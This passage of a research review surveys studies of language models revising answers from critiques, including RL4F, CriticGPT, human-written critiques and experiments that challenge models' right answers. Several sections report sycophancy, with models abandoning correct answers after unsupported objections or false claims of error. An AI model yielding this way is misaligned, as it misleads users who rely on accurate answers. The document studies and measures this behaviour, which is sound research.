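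Retrieval did better in planning, partly because some test plans nearly duplicated training plans. Akyürek and colleagues found seven test plans that matched a training plan except for one concept, such as "food" in place of "noodle". MemPrompt did very well on those seven and failed on the rest. The near-copies probably come from Tandon and colleagues, who had created extra examples by replacing a word in the goal.

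### What happened in individual revisions

The published transcripts show how the totals came about, but Akyürek and colleagues chose which ones to print, so the examples can't be used to estimate how often each outcome occurred.

In the first sorting transcript, the supervised critic flagged "melted" in a correctly sorted list. GPT-3's change put the wrong word in two of the twelve positions, reducing the score from 1 to 0.83. The reward-trained critic correctly identified the list as sorted, and GPT-3 left it unchanged.

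Neither critique led GPT-3 to correct the second list. GPT-3 had written "injustice" instead of "unjust", and had wrongly placed "injustice" after "inseparable" and "boosters" after "businessmen". The supervised critic's feedback was that "unjust" was missing. GPT-3 didn't add the word, but moved "injustice" in front of "inseparable". The reward-trained critic produced a better critique, that "injustice" had replaced "unjust", but GPT-3 changed nothing. Neither critique mentioned "boosters", so the list would have stayed wrong even if GPT-3 had followed either one exactly.

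The original list and both revisions have the same inverse Levenshtein score, 0.64. Reward training would therefore not have favored the more accurate critique in this case, because the reward depends on how well the reviser uses a critique, and GPT-3 could not improve the list with either one.

The planning transcripts contain more failures of this kind. In one plan for riding the bus, a person opened the door, walked out, locked up and rode the bus. The supervised critic output that you have to be in the house before you can get out, which is true but unhelpful. GPT-3 then swapped two steps, so that the person walked out before opening the door. The reward-trained critic identified a step that was missing, "You have to be at the bus stop before you can ride it," but GPT-3 wrongly put the walk to the bus stop after the bus ride.

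When critiquing a plan to visit a hardware store, the supervised critic wrote, "You can't pay for groceries if you don't pay for the groceries." GPT-3 responded by adding a second payment. The reward-trained critic correctly objected that the plan began with paying for the items, but GPT-3 only moved the payment to second place, still before any shopping. Akyürek and colleagues acknowledge in their project summary, *rl4f blog* (2023), that some revisions were no better than the originals even though the critiques were reasonable.

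The reward-trained critic could also produce a critique with a false premise. A plan for turning on a computer had the steps "press the power switch" and "relax until the computer boots up", in that order. According to the critique, pressing the switch must come before relaxing. GPT-3 treated this as a correction and reversed the two steps. The supervised critic did less damage here. Its critique about not having a power switch only led GPT-3 to insert a search for the switch that the plan already contained.

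False or irrelevant remarks sometimes ended up in the summaries. One question was how a man called Gary felt about his life. The supervised critic's suggestion was to mention that he gets a friend for dinner, and GPT-3 appended this, along with the critic's comment that the text mentions "other examples of a friendship". The reward-trained critic's suggestion was to mention that Gary was angry and had a son, Steven, and GPT-3 added both points. Akyürek and colleagues counted this as an improvement because the anger was relevant, though the son's name doesn't help answer the question.

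GPT-3 did not revise its answer after every critique. In one example, the supervised critic's feedback was that a summary left out the killing of a friend. The story contained no killing, and GPT-3 returned the summary unchanged. In the same example, the reward-trained critic's feedback was that a student named Jeffery was unsure how to ask a girl on a date. GPT-3 added a sentence about this but kept the earlier sentence, which said that the girl lacked the courage to ask him.

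### Scores for planning and summarizing

Akyürek and colleagues reported five measures for these two tasks. The table below shows the average of the three ROUGE scores and the BLEURT score. This average is what the critic learned to raise. BLEURT is a learned measure of similarity; higher scores are better, and negative values are normal.

| Source of critiques | Planning, mean ROUGE | Planning, BLEURT | Summaries, mean ROUGE | Summaries, BLEURT |
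|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Improve the answer." | 10.7 | −1.07 | 50.4 | 0.09 |
| Supervised critic | 12.8 | −1.02 | 50.1 | 0.06 |
| MemPrompt | 11.8 | −1.18 | 44.9 | 0.09 |
| Reward-trained critic | 14.8 | −0.92 | 52.0 | 0.10 |
| People (gold) | 28.9 | −0.69 | 54.8 | 0.22 |

The results have no row for the original plans and summaries, so they cannot show that any critic made them worse. They can only be compared with direct revision, and by that comparison the supervised critic does not look especially harmful. In planning, it did better than direct revision on every measure except ROUGE-2. In summarizing, it did slightly worse on four of the five measures and slightly better on ROUGE-2. *RL4F* shows severe harm only in sorting, the one task in which the example critiques came from a program and many first attempts needed no repair.

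The planning scores are so low that they are unlikely to be for whole plans. GPT-3 changed only a step or two of each plan, so the rest should have overlapped heavily with the reference. The scores probably compare GPT-3's proposed edit with the edit in the dataset. That would also explain why there is no row for unrevised plans, which have no edit to compare, but this explanation doesn't apply to the summaries.

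The reward-trained critic scored higher than the supervised one in both planning and summarizing. In planning, its ROUGE-1 score was 22.1, against 19.4 for the supervised critic. The standard deviations over five runs were 0.5 and 1.4, so the difference is probably not due to chance, although the test set had only 169 plans. Both critics still scored far below human critiques. The reward-trained critic closed about a fifth of the gap in mean ROUGE between direct revision and human critiques in planning, and about a third in summarizing.

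Akyürek and colleagues tried three sizes of T5 as the critic in the planning task, from 60 million to 770 million parameters. Scores rose clearly with size for the critics trained on reward, but there was no similar trend for the supervised critics. If the supervised critics had failed mainly because they were too small, the largest should have done better. But there were only 253 training examples, so a shortage of data may have held all the supervised critics back.

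### Whether the critiques remained readable

Akyürek and colleagues used the term semantic drift for the risk that a reward-trained critic's language stops making sense to people. They read samples of the critiques and found that nearly all of those for sorting and planning were grammatical. The critiques of summaries were often repetitive or generic, stating that the answer was wrong and should be fixed. They suggested that critiques stayed readable because GPT-3 responds better to natural language than to gibberish, but left a firmer conclusion to future work.

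The KL penalty may also have played a part, but the experiments did not include a critic trained without it. In the sorting experiment, the penalty's weight β started at 0.00001, a thousandth of its initial value in the other two tasks, so the penalty was almost absent at first. The sorting critiques still remained simple stock sentences.

Grammatical critiques were not always meaningful. The reward-trained critic wrote that a plan to pick up a kettle "tells you to reach for the kettle before you reach for it". GPT-3 then removed the step "extend hand out", and Akyürek and colleagues approved of the change, interpreting the critique as a complaint about redundancy. A person relying on the critique alone would have had to guess what was wrong with the plan.

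### Did mismatched examples cause the harm?

Akyürek and colleagues attributed the supervised critic's failure in sorting to a mismatch between the errors the program inserted and those GPT-3 made. One difference is that the program put a single fault into each list it damaged, while GPT-3's lists sometimes had several, as in the "boosters" example.

They inferred this from the scores and ran no experiment to test it, although they could have trained another critic by imitation alone on the 10,000 lists with GPT-3's own attempts from the reward stage. Reward training had the critic work on GPT-3's real attempts and also changed its objective from copying critiques to improving revisions. Comparing the supervised critic with the reward-trained one therefore cannot separate the effects of these two changes.

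The explanation also accounts for the critic's mistakes on wrong lists better than its mistakes on right ones. Unfamiliar errors could make the critic overlook or misname faults in wrong lists. But a correctly sorted list looks the same whether the program or GPT-3 produced it, and most of the program's lists were correct, so unfamiliar errors don't obviously explain why the critic would invent a fault in a right list, as it did with "melted". The fall from 63.7% to 38.9% can only have come from right lists that GPT-3 spoiled. A simpler possibility is that imitation never taught the critic to check alphabetical order reliably. The critic also sampled its critiques with some randomness, which would add false complaints. These alternatives are equally untested. Supervised critics trained without template-made sentences about shuffled lists have since had mixed results. In *Critique-RL*, they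 helped on one set of mathematics problems but could lower accuracy on another.

More recent evidence supports part of the mismatch idea. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained small models, without a separate critic, to notice and correct errors in their own step-by-step work. The models multiplied four-digit numbers and solved small Sudoku puzzles. In a fifth of the training examples, the researchers replaced one to four correct steps with wrong ones, each followed by an admission of the mistake and the correct step.

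The planted multiplication errors were designed to resemble real ones, and for the model Gemma 3, 99% of a sample of real errors turned up among 10,000 planted ones. Yet after training, Gemma recognised 83% of planted multiplication errors and only 20% of errors that a model had made naturally. A Qwen model recognised 78% of the natural errors but corrected only 40%, whereas it corrected 99% of the planted ones. It often flagged a mistake and then repeated the wrong step.

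Training on artificial errors can fail even when they include almost all the real ones. Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because randomly planted errors do not reproduce the context in which a model makes a particular error. But all their correction tests started from a wrong step, so they measured how often a model missed an error or repaired it badly, not how often it claimed an error in correct work. Such false claims hurt GPT-3's results most in the sorting experiment.

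## Studies of critiques written by people

When a model revises an answer using a critique written by a person, the revision is usually better than the original. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues found this with summaries of Reddit posts in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), and again a year later with much more data. Human critiques also led to the best scores in the planning and summarizing experiments by Akyürek and colleagues, whose gold critiques for sorting came from a program. Human critiques did not lower average quality in any of these experiments, although one result suggests that they can when an answer is already good.

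The evidence is narrower than one might expect from the number of papers. Saunders et al. and McAleese et al. collected many human critiques but used them mainly to train and evaluate critics, and their main comparisons do not include revisions based on human critiques. All of these critiques were also sincere attempts to find faults, whereas other researchers have challenged models' correct answers with objections they knew were wrong.

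### Human critiques of summaries

Scheurer and colleagues first checked whether models could follow feedback. They gave each model program-generated sentences, such as "You are such a jerk, and a nice person, and an idiot", and asked it to remove one to three of the insults and change nothing else. GPT-3 models with roughly 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters produced the exact target about 1% of the time. A model with about 6.7 billion parameters did so 8.7% of the time, and the largest, with 175 billion, 38.5%. At the largest size, the version trained to follow instructions did no better (35.6%). The test was strict. In this example, a model that removed the right word but kept a comma that the target dropped would have failed.

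The team used only the largest models after that. An instruction-following version of GPT-3 summarised 100 Reddit posts, two members of the team wrote feedback on each summary, and the model wrote 20 revisions. A program then chose the revision whose content was most similar to the feedback. Two other members of the team preferred the chosen revision to the original 67% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. The chosen revisions included at least one point from the feedback 72% of the time, compared with 15% for revisions made without feedback.

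In the same experiment, feedback may have made revisions worse when the original summary ranked high. The evaluators ranked five summaries of each post: the original, three revisions and one by the person who wrote the post. When the original came fourth, revisions made with feedback beat it 83% of the time and direct revisions 49% of the time. When the original came second, revisions made with feedback beat it only 7.8% of the time and direct revisions 31% of the time.

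Much of this pattern follows from how the cases were sorted. If an original ranks second with no ties, exactly one of the other four summaries beat it, so their average win rate has to be 25%. Direct revision also often returned an exact copy, which counted as half a win. But 7.8% is well below 25%, and there are reasons to expect that revising did some real damage. The prompt told the model that incorporating the feedback mattered most, and even favourable feedback asked for changes. One critique began "The summary is good but should mention more details" and went on to request several. Summaries were limited to 48 tokens, so new details may have replaced better ones.

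A sound critique could also lead to a poor revision. One post was about whether to spend Mother's Day with a boyfriend's parents. The human reviewer correctly asked the model to mention that the couple had not discussed a future together. In one revision, the model dropped the poster's question about whether the visit was too soon and advised her to go, which the reviewer had not suggested.

In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) replaced the team's own feedback with feedback from 31 hired annotators, who each described the most important shortcoming of a summary. New evaluators compared the revisions with the originals on 500 posts, where a score of 50% would mean no improvement.

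| Revision | Preferred to the original | Fixed the main shortcoming |
|---|---|---|
| Without a critique | 59.4% | 30.8% |
| With a human critique | 63.9% | 49.6% |
| With a human critique, best of five | 69.1% | 57.4% |

Direct revision produced about two thirds of the improvement that revision with human critiques did (9.4 versus 13.9 points). The 4.5-point difference is only about one and a half standard errors, if the two results are treated as independent. The best-of-five result is not a fair comparison with direct revision, because the model wrote and ranked several revisions only when it had a critique. The critiques had a much clearer effect on which faults the model fixed, but it still failed to fix the main shortcoming about half the time when a person had pointed it out.

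Scheurer and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on 5,000 of the best-of-five revisions to teach it to write a good summary on the first attempt. Evaluators preferred its summaries to human ones 31.3% of the time, compared with 28.9% for a model trained on the human summaries and 27.3% for one trained on the unrevised summaries. This model learned from the revised summaries, not from the critiques, so the result does not show what happens when a critic imitates human critiques.

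Who wrote the critiques seems to have mattered. With 100 examples, the 2022 method produced a better summariser than the instruction-following model it started from, but the 2023 method produced a worse one. Scheurer and colleagues suspect that the feedback was a significant reason. In 2022 the researchers had often spelled out what the new summary should contain, whereas the annotators' feedback in 2023 was more varied. Choosing the revision most similar to the feedback had worked in 2022, but in 2023 it was no better than choosing at random.

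### Why direct revision was hard to beat

Saunders and colleagues asked contractors to write summaries on particular topics, criticise model-written summaries, and then revise those summaries to answer their own critiques. They trained a model to imitate the contractors on all three tasks. They removed the critique from half of the revision examples, so the model also learned to revise without one.

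The direct-revision baseline was therefore much stronger than a bare instruction to improve an answer. The model had learned to go straight from a flawed summary to a repaired one by training on revisions that people made with a specific fault in mind. Human critiques had shaped those revisions, even though the model no longer saw the critiques.

The test compared revisions based on the model's own critiques with direct revisions. After each revision, the model compared the old and new summaries and kept whichever it judged less likely to contain a flaw, so it could reject a harmful revision. Without that option, small models did exceptionally badly at revising from critiques.

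For large models, revising with critiques appeared to beat direct revision only if the model wrote several critiques and chose the one it rated most helpful. Direct revision can also use that extra computation. When the model wrote eight direct revisions and picked the best, the result was at least competitive with critique-based revision and possibly better.

In some cases the critique pointed out a flaw that a large model could already see. A summary of an article about a cricket tournament left out the winner, and the model's best critique was that the summary should name it. The revision based on that critique and the direct revision, made without a critique, both added the same sentence, "Sri Lanka won the tournament". Saunders and colleagues drew their published examples from cases where all the revisions were improvements, so this example shows how a tie can arise but is not evidence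 of how often ties occur.

They also found that the model could detect more than its critiques contained. Its estimates of whether each of two summaries had a flaw identified the better summary more reliably than people could by checking the critiques it wrote. A direct revision can draw on everything the model has detected, while a critique may limit the revision to a single point. This is a plausible reason why direct revision works well, though Saunders and colleagues did not test it.

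Human critiques might have done better than the model's own, since other contractors judged them helpful substantially more often on summaries with known faults. But a critique that a person finds helpful does not necessarily help a model revise its answer.

### Mistakes in human critiques

People also make false criticisms. Saunders and colleagues had contractors write summaries with a deliberate, well-hidden flaw, and asked others to criticise them. The summary writers judged 73% of those critiques valid, so more than a quarter were mistaken or at least disputed. The critics found the hidden flaw only 27% of the time. They found it 45% of the time when they could consult model-written critiques, and the share of critiques judged valid barely changed (71%).

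These figures don't measure how often people find fault with a correct answer, because every summary in this test had a flaw. Contractors did show some sign of restraint when they worked alone on ordinary model-written summaries, finding nothing to criticise in 46% of them. When they could see the model's critiques, that share fell to 22%, and their average rating of the summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. The critiques may have helped them notice more real faults, or may have made them harsher.

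McAleese and colleagues found that human contractors missed many of the bugs planted in computer code, and caught far fewer than either CriticGPT or ordinary ChatGPT did. The contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of 50 minutes on each critique. The researchers attributed the gap mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, then to their limited knowledge of particular software libraries, and then to the difficulty of the bugs. They added that some people could surely outperform the models.

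CriticGPT's advantage in finding bugs came with a drawback that could be serious for a model that revises its answers. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also contained more invented bugs and more nitpicks, which are complaints too minor to matter.

### Critics trained on human preferences

CriticGPT's reward was a prediction of how contractors would rate its critiques. Training maximised the average of this predicted rating, r(x, y, c), which does not depend on the revised answer y′.

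Unlike imitation, training on human ratings can discourage false claims, because a critique with an obvious one can receive a low rating. The contractors were well placed to judge, since they had usually just planted a bug in the program being critiqued. They preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on programs with planted bugs, and 63% of the time on programs with naturally occurring errors.

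But a rating doesn't show how a model would revise its answer after reading the critique. A contractor who already knows the bug may understand a hint that is too vague for a model to use. McAleese and colleagues also warned that contractors may struggle to check obscure claims, so they could give a good rating to a claim that is convincing but made up.

Ratings can also penalize false claims too lightly. McAleese and colleagues describe two critiques of a buggy program, one that identifies a serious bug but adds a false claim and another that makes two minor complaints. A rater might reasonably prefer the first, which is arguably more useful. Because the program is already wrong, acting on the false claim can do little further harm. In a correct program, acting on the same claim could break working code, and there would be no benefit from finding a serious bug to offset the harm.

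Most of the programs used to train CriticGPT contained planted bugs. McAleese and colleagues also collected ratings of critiques of unaltered programs, but contractors agreed less often about those critiques, and training on them produced worse critics. Relying mostly on planted bugs was sensible for a tool meant to find bugs, but it gave the critic less practice in leaving good work alone. That practice matters more when a model acts on every criticism.

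McAleese and colleagues could adjust how much the finished critic complained. They had it write 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest value of

predicted rating + λ × number of criticised passages

A larger λ favours longer critiques, which identify more real bugs but also report more that don't exist. The right setting depends on who uses the critique. A programmer can delete a false comment, so a fairly large λ may be worthwhile, but a model that revises its answer by following the critique needs a smaller one.

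A related problem arises when a model criticises two answers and then chooses between them. A random choice is right half the time, so rewarding correct choices can reinforce bad critiques. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, used a small set of human critiques to train a second model that lists the points a good critique should cover. If the critique gets m points right, omits u and misstates e, its score is

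2m / (2m + u + 2e)

A critique that covers three of four listed points scores 0.86 if it omits the fourth and 0.75 if it misstates it. The training reward includes this score only if the final choice is correct. Li and colleagues reported better judgments on all seven of their tests than with methods that rewarded the choice alone. However, an invented error unrelated to any listed point does not lower the score. The tests also measured how well the model chose between answers, not whether its critiques improved them.

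### What happens when good critiques are damaged

Cen and colleagues tested directly which qualities of a human critique matter. Each of their approximately 20,000 examples contained a draft video description, an expert's critique and the corrected description. They held back 5,000 examples for testing and used the rest to train Qwen3-VL-8B, an openly available model with 8 billion parameters. They trained it to describe videos, judge whether a description was the draft or the corrected version, and write critiques. For descriptions that were already correct, the training critique was "The caption is accurate and requires no edits."

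They then had Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro damage the critiques in three ways and trained the model again on each damaged set:

- To make a critique inaccurate, Gemini replaced a correct point with a false one. "The man is wearing black, not white" became "the man is wearing blue, not white". If the description had no errors, Gemini inserted a false complaint.
- To make it incomplete, Gemini removed a necessary correction. It left no-change critiques as they were.
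- To make it less constructive, Gemini removed the remedy but kept the complaint, as in "the man is not wearing white".

The table also includes critiques that Gemini wrote and the experts' critiques before a second expert had checked them. The scores for descriptions and critiques are BLEU-4, which measures how many short runs of words a text shares with a reference. The first row comes from a separate experiment in which the model trained only on corrected descriptions.

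| Critiques used in training | Descriptions | Correct judgments | Critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 50.9% | 5.5 |
| By Gemini, without seeing the video | 10.9 | 44.5% | 21.1 |
| By Gemini, with the video | 12.7 | 62.0% | 26.2 |
| By experts, made inaccurate | 12.1 | 47.1% | 21.9 |
| By experts, made incomplete | 12.5 | 56.6% | 28.7 |
| By experts, remedy removed | 13.4 | 67.2% | 32.9 |
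| By experts, before the second check | 14.8 | 73.1% | 35.7 |
| By experts, after the second check | 18.2 | 89.8% | 41.7 |

Every kind of damage to the critiques lowered every score. The undamaged critiques and the preference labels together raised the score for descriptions by 6.2 points over training on descriptions alone. Removing the remedies from the critiques reduced that gain to 1.4 points, and making the critiques inaccurate reduced it to 0.1. Critiques that Gemini made up without seeing the video left the model slightly worse at describing videos than training without critiques.

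The scores for critiques are the least informative. The test compares the model's critiques with the experts' originals, which include remedies. If the model has learned to leave out the remedy, its critiques will share fewer words with the originals, whether or not its complaints are correct.

Inaccuracy did the most harm, but the inaccurate version combined two faults. In the clothing example, the critic correctly says that the man is not wearing white but proposes the wrong correction. In the descriptions without errors, the inserted complaint is a false-premise critique. Only the inaccurate version replaced no-change critiques with complaints, and so taught the model to find fault with correct work. The experiment does not show how much of the loss came from each fault. The three versions may also have differed in how much of each critique they damaged, so the order of their results is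 not a firm ranking of the three qualities.

These scores describe models after training and do not show what a reviser does when it reads a damaged critique. If the critique claims that the man is wearing blue, the reviser will probably replace one wrong colour with another. If the critique only denies that he is wearing white, the reviser will probably have to look at the video again or guess.

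With inaccurate critiques, the model's share of correct judgments fell to 47.1%, slightly below chance. This is puzzling because, if only the critiques had changed, the training labels would still have identified the corrected descriptions as better, and the model should have learned something from them. The drop would make more sense if the damaged critiques had also been used to produce new, faulty descriptions for training, but that is a guess. In the second check, correct judgments rose from 73.1% to 89.8%, but better critiques may not explain the whole gain because the second expert also corrected the descriptions.

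### Why earlier critiques were weaker

Cen and colleagues argue that earlier projects, including one by Saunders and colleagues, often collected critiques that identified errors without correcting them. This criticism is only partly fair. One contractor in the Saunders study wrote, "The response misconstrues certain details of the text," which doesn't tell a reviser which details are wrong or how to correct them. But another wrote that the answer should mention that a character "is able to work under the worst circumstances", which tells the reviser what to add.

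Some critiques were incomplete by design. Saunders and colleagues asked for one issue per critique and collected several critiques of each summary. Scheurer and colleagues asked for only the most important shortcoming, though their annotators reported that this covered everything important in 92% of cases. A critique that omits some flaws can still be accurate and useful.

Who wrote the revision probably mattered more. In the study by Saunders and colleagues, the contractors revised the answers themselves, so a vague critique caused no trouble because they knew what they had meant. In the video study, a model wrote the revision, so an expert who forgot to give the remedy would often find out at once.

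Cen and colleagues also selected and paid people for accuracy. They chose about 3% of more than 600 applicants, all with experience in fields such as film-making, after six exams that covered over 150 videos. Those chosen then had a month of paid training. Experts earned a bonus when a reviewer found no errors in their work, and reviewers earned one for each valid correction. Even these people made enough mistakes, such as confusing a person's left with the left side of the picture, for the reviewers' check to matter.

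The experts saw what the model did with each critique, so they had much the same information as a reward-trained critic gets. The model that later imitated their critiques did not get that feedback, but it still did better on all three tasks than versions of the same model trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of preferred outputs relative to rejected ones. Its judgments were correct 89.8% of the time, against 80.8% with DPO. Its critiques scored 41.7 on BLEU-4, against 25.5, though BLEU-4 favours imitation because it measures resemblance to the experts' wording. The judgment scores do not depend on wording, so they suggest that imitation can work well when the examples are made this carefully, at least for judging descriptions.

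## Experiments that challenge a right answer

A false-premise critique does harm only if the reviser acts on it. GPT-3 could have checked the claim that "melted" was out of place and left the list unchanged. To study the reviser's role, researchers usually challenge a model's right answers with a sentence or two, without using a trained critic, and count how many answers the model abandons. Because the answers stay the same while the challenge varies, differences in that count show which features of a challenge affect the model's revisions. In this section, the breakage rate is the share of right answers that the model abandons, and the correction rate is the share of wrong answers that it corrects.

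### Self-correction in 2023

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer a question, review the answer and then answer again using the review. GPT-3.5's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 75.9% to 74.7% after two rounds. On CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday matters, its accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round, which means it changed at least about half of its right answers.

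The wording of the request may have contributed, since "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer" implies that there are problems. In one published exchange, GPT-3.5 correctly calculated that a man who eats two yogurts a day, priced at four for $5.00, would spend $75 over thirty days. After the request, it replied that it had made a mistake in the calculation and gave a wrong final figure.

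Neutral requests lowered accuracy too. When Huang and colleagues told models to assume that the answer "could be either correct or incorrect", GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy in mathematics fell from 91.5% to 88.0% after one round and Llama 2's from 62.0% to 43.5%. With the mildest of three wordings, GPT-4 Turbo answered only one fewer question in 200 correctly, but every wording lowered Llama 2's accuracy on CommonSenseQA by at least 26 points. Huang and colleagues did not try the loaded request on these two models, so their results do not show how much the presupposition added to the drop.

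Huang and colleagues also explained why earlier studies had reported gains. Some had used the answer key to stop revision once an answer was right. With that help, GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA rose to 89.7% instead of falling. In one *Self-Refine* task, the model had to write sentences using 20 to 30 given concepts, but the first prompt did not clearly ask for all of them. When Huang and colleagues added that requirement to the first prompt, the model covered 81.8% of the concepts on its first attempt, compared with 61.1% after revision under the original prompt. Revising then reduced coverage to 75.1%.

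"Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet" is now best read as a description of 2023 models. In a 2024 study by Yang and colleagues, Qwen2.5 72B changed almost none of its right answers when the question was repeated. The explanation in Huang and colleagues' paper still holds up better than its title. They argued that the models could not judge whether their own reasoning was correct, and a model with that weakness will revise good answers along with bad ones.

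### Telling a model that it was wrong

*Epistemic Regret Minimization* (Chang and Geng, 2026) came closer to isolating the presupposition. Models read a short scenario and answered yes or no to whether a causal claim about it was valid. One scenario described the US government's policy of poisoning industrial alcohol during Prohibition, with the claim that this policy significantly increased alcohol-related deaths. The benchmark's correct answer is no, because stricter enforcement could have led to both more poisoning and more desperate drinking.

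An experiment in April 2026 tested six kinds of second message. For three of them, another model, GPT-4o, wrote a critique of the reasoning without being given the right answer. Three of the six also said that the tested model's earlier evaluation was incorrect, whether or not it was. Each kind of message followed about 49 right answers from each tested model, 170 wrong answers from GPT-4 Turbo and about 1,350 wrong answers from GPT-5.2. The last column applies the accuracy formula to GPT-4 Turbo's rates, starting from its initial accuracy of 87.5%.

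| Second message | GPT-4 Turbo, wrong answers repaired | GPT-4 Turbo, right answers broken | GPT-5.2, wrong answers repaired | GPT-5.2, right answers broken | GPT-4 Turbo, accuracy if it revised everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" | 53.5% | 6.1% | 93.8% | 0.0% | 89% |
| "Incorrect", no critique | 81.8% | 30.6% | 84.5% | 30.0% | 71% |
| "Incorrect", with the benchmark's explanation | 89.4% | 6.1% | 92.6% | 14.3% | 93% |
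| Critique of the causal reasoning | 55.9% | 0.0% | 93.1% | 0.0% | 94% |
| Critique without causal terms | 34.5% | 0.0% | 92.1% | 0.0% | 92% |
| "Incorrect", with the causal critique | 84.7% | 10.2% | 91.4% | 27.1% | 89% |

When the causal critique also claimed that the answer contained an error, the breakage rate rose from 0 to 10.2% for GPT-4 Turbo and from 0 to 27.1% for GPT-5.2. Across the messages that made this claim, GPT-4 Turbo gave up 23 of 147 right answers and GPT-5.2 gave up 35 of 147. Across the messages that did not, GPT-4 Turbo gave up 3 of 147 and GPT-5.2 gave up 0 of 146. These differences are too large to attribute to chance, although a count of 0 in 49 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%.

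The claim of an error also made GPT-4 Turbo correct many more wrong answers. But on a yes-or-no question, a model told it was wrong can switch to the only other answer without reasoning any better. Even so, adding the claim to the causal critique would lower overall accuracy from 94% to 89%, because GPT-4 Turbo started with seven times as many right answers as wrong ones.

The benchmark's explanation gives the reasons for the correct answer, so a model that had answered correctly received a false claim that it was wrong and an argument for its own answer. Both models gave up far fewer right answers than when they received the claim alone, which suggests that they took some account of the argument. GPT-5.2 still gave up one right answer in seven.

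The zeros for critique alone are weak evidence that the model can resist false criticism, because GPT-4o may have found little to criticise in reasoning that led to a right answer. The experiment shows that telling a model it made an error is dangerous, but not that detailed false criticism is safe without that announcement.

GPT-5.2's figures may also be unreliable. Between February and April, its error rate on the same 1,360 scenarios rose from 3.7% to about 99%. Chang and Geng suggest that OpenAI may have changed the model behind the interface, but a fault in the test could also have caused the jump. The later run's 1,350 wrong answers would leave only about ten right ones, which is too few for 49 tests per message unless the right answers came from the earlier run.

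### Whether stronger models give in more often

Chang and Geng claim that stronger models are more vulnerable to challenges that offer no reasons. They base this on a smaller test in which they asked models whether they were sure, without saying their answers were wrong. GPT-5.2 gave up 20% of its right answers, GPT-4 Turbo 5%, and four other models none.

Each model had only 20 right answers, so GPT-5.2 gave up four and GPT-4 Turbo gave up one. Even a gap of four against none would arise by chance about one time in ten. The results for critiques in the same test include breakage rates of 0.5% and 8%, which are impossible with 20 answers because each answer counts for 5%.

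The pattern does not follow accuracy on the benchmark either. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged 98.5% of the scenarios correctly at first, more than GPT-5.2's 96.3%, and gave up no right answers. When asked "Are you sure?" in the April run, GPT-5.2 changed none of its right answers and GPT-4 Turbo changed 6.1%. Simply telling the models they were wrong had about the same effect on both.

In two larger experiments in the same study, however, the weaker model was affected more. Each used 1,000 scenarios per model, though neither included GPT-5.2. In the first, Chang and Geng answered the model with a false causal claim in an authoritative tone. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 92.4% to 83.6%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 99.4% to 95.4%. In the second, GPT-3.5 gave 16 fewer right answers after authoritative critiques than after polite ones, while GPT-4o gave the same number after both. The study as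 a whole does not support the claim that more able models are more vulnerable.

### Giving in to pressure and responding to evidence

A reviser that never changed its answers could not be misled by false critiques, but it also could not benefit from true ones. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) therefore measured two kinds of answer change in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*. (Sycophancy is a model's tendency to go along with its user.) The first is unsupported yielding, in which the model gives up a right answer after an objection that contains no new evidence. The second is rational updating, in which the model corrects a wrong answer after reading evidence.

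The objection consisted of a specific wrong answer and a question about whether the model was sure. The evidence was a reference note, such as the opening of a Wikipedia article or a worked solution. In another condition, the same note appeared as the user's own opinion. The table averages the results over four sets of questions.

| Model | Right answers given up after an objection | Wrong answers corrected with a reference note | Wrong answers corrected with the same note as the user's opinion |
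|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

Qwen3 yielded to pressure about a quarter as often as Llama 3.1 but updated on evidence almost as often, so a model can resist pressure without ignoring evidence. Yielding also varied greatly by subject. Gemma gave up 20.0% of its right answers on mathematical word problems and 96.4% on fact-checking questions.

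Ma and colleagues then trained the models with DPO to keep right answers under pressure, to update on evidence, or to do both. Training for resistance often blocked justified corrections. On the fact-checking questions, it lowered Llama 3.1's yielding by 32.9 points and its updating on reference notes by 53.7 points. With those effects, the training increases the number of right final answers only if right answers that meet an unfounded objection outnumber wrong answers that meet sound evidence by more than about 1.6 to 1. On the word problems, training Llama 3.1 to update on evidence raised its updating by 15.0 points but also raised its yielding by 11.7.

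Resistance training did not always reduce updating. On questions about little-known people and things, it lowered Llama 3.1's yielding by 41.9 points and raised its updating by 9.6 points. Training for both goals at once worked better overall, but it failed to improve both in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and question set. On all four question sets, Qwen3, the most resistant model before training, yielded more often after resistance training.

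To find the cause, Ma and colleagues ranked the models' neurons by how strongly they affected the choice between the right and the wrong answer when a second message arrived. On a test of common misconceptions, 32 to 45 of the 50 most influential neurons for yielding were also among the top 50 for updating. If the two kinds of change depend on the same components, suppressing one will tend to suppress the other. But both rankings compare conversations with and without a second message, so some of the overlap may come from neurons that respond to any second message.

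All the evidence in these tests was true. The experiment did not include critiques that give wrong reasons, as false-premise critiques often do.

### Where in training the yielding arises

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) did use objections with false reasons. They put mathematical and medical questions to three families of models whose developers publish a copy after each main stage of training. When a model answered correctly, GPT-5.5 generated a plausible wrong answer and false support for it. The rebuttals ranged from a simple contradiction to a false citation. The researchers gave the model each rebuttal both after its answer and before the question in a new conversation.

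The base model has only learned to predict text. It is then trained with supervised fine-tuning, followed by preference training with DPO or a similar method. The table shows how often each copy changed a right answer to a wrong one, apparently as a share of its initially right answers.

| Model family | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
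| SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
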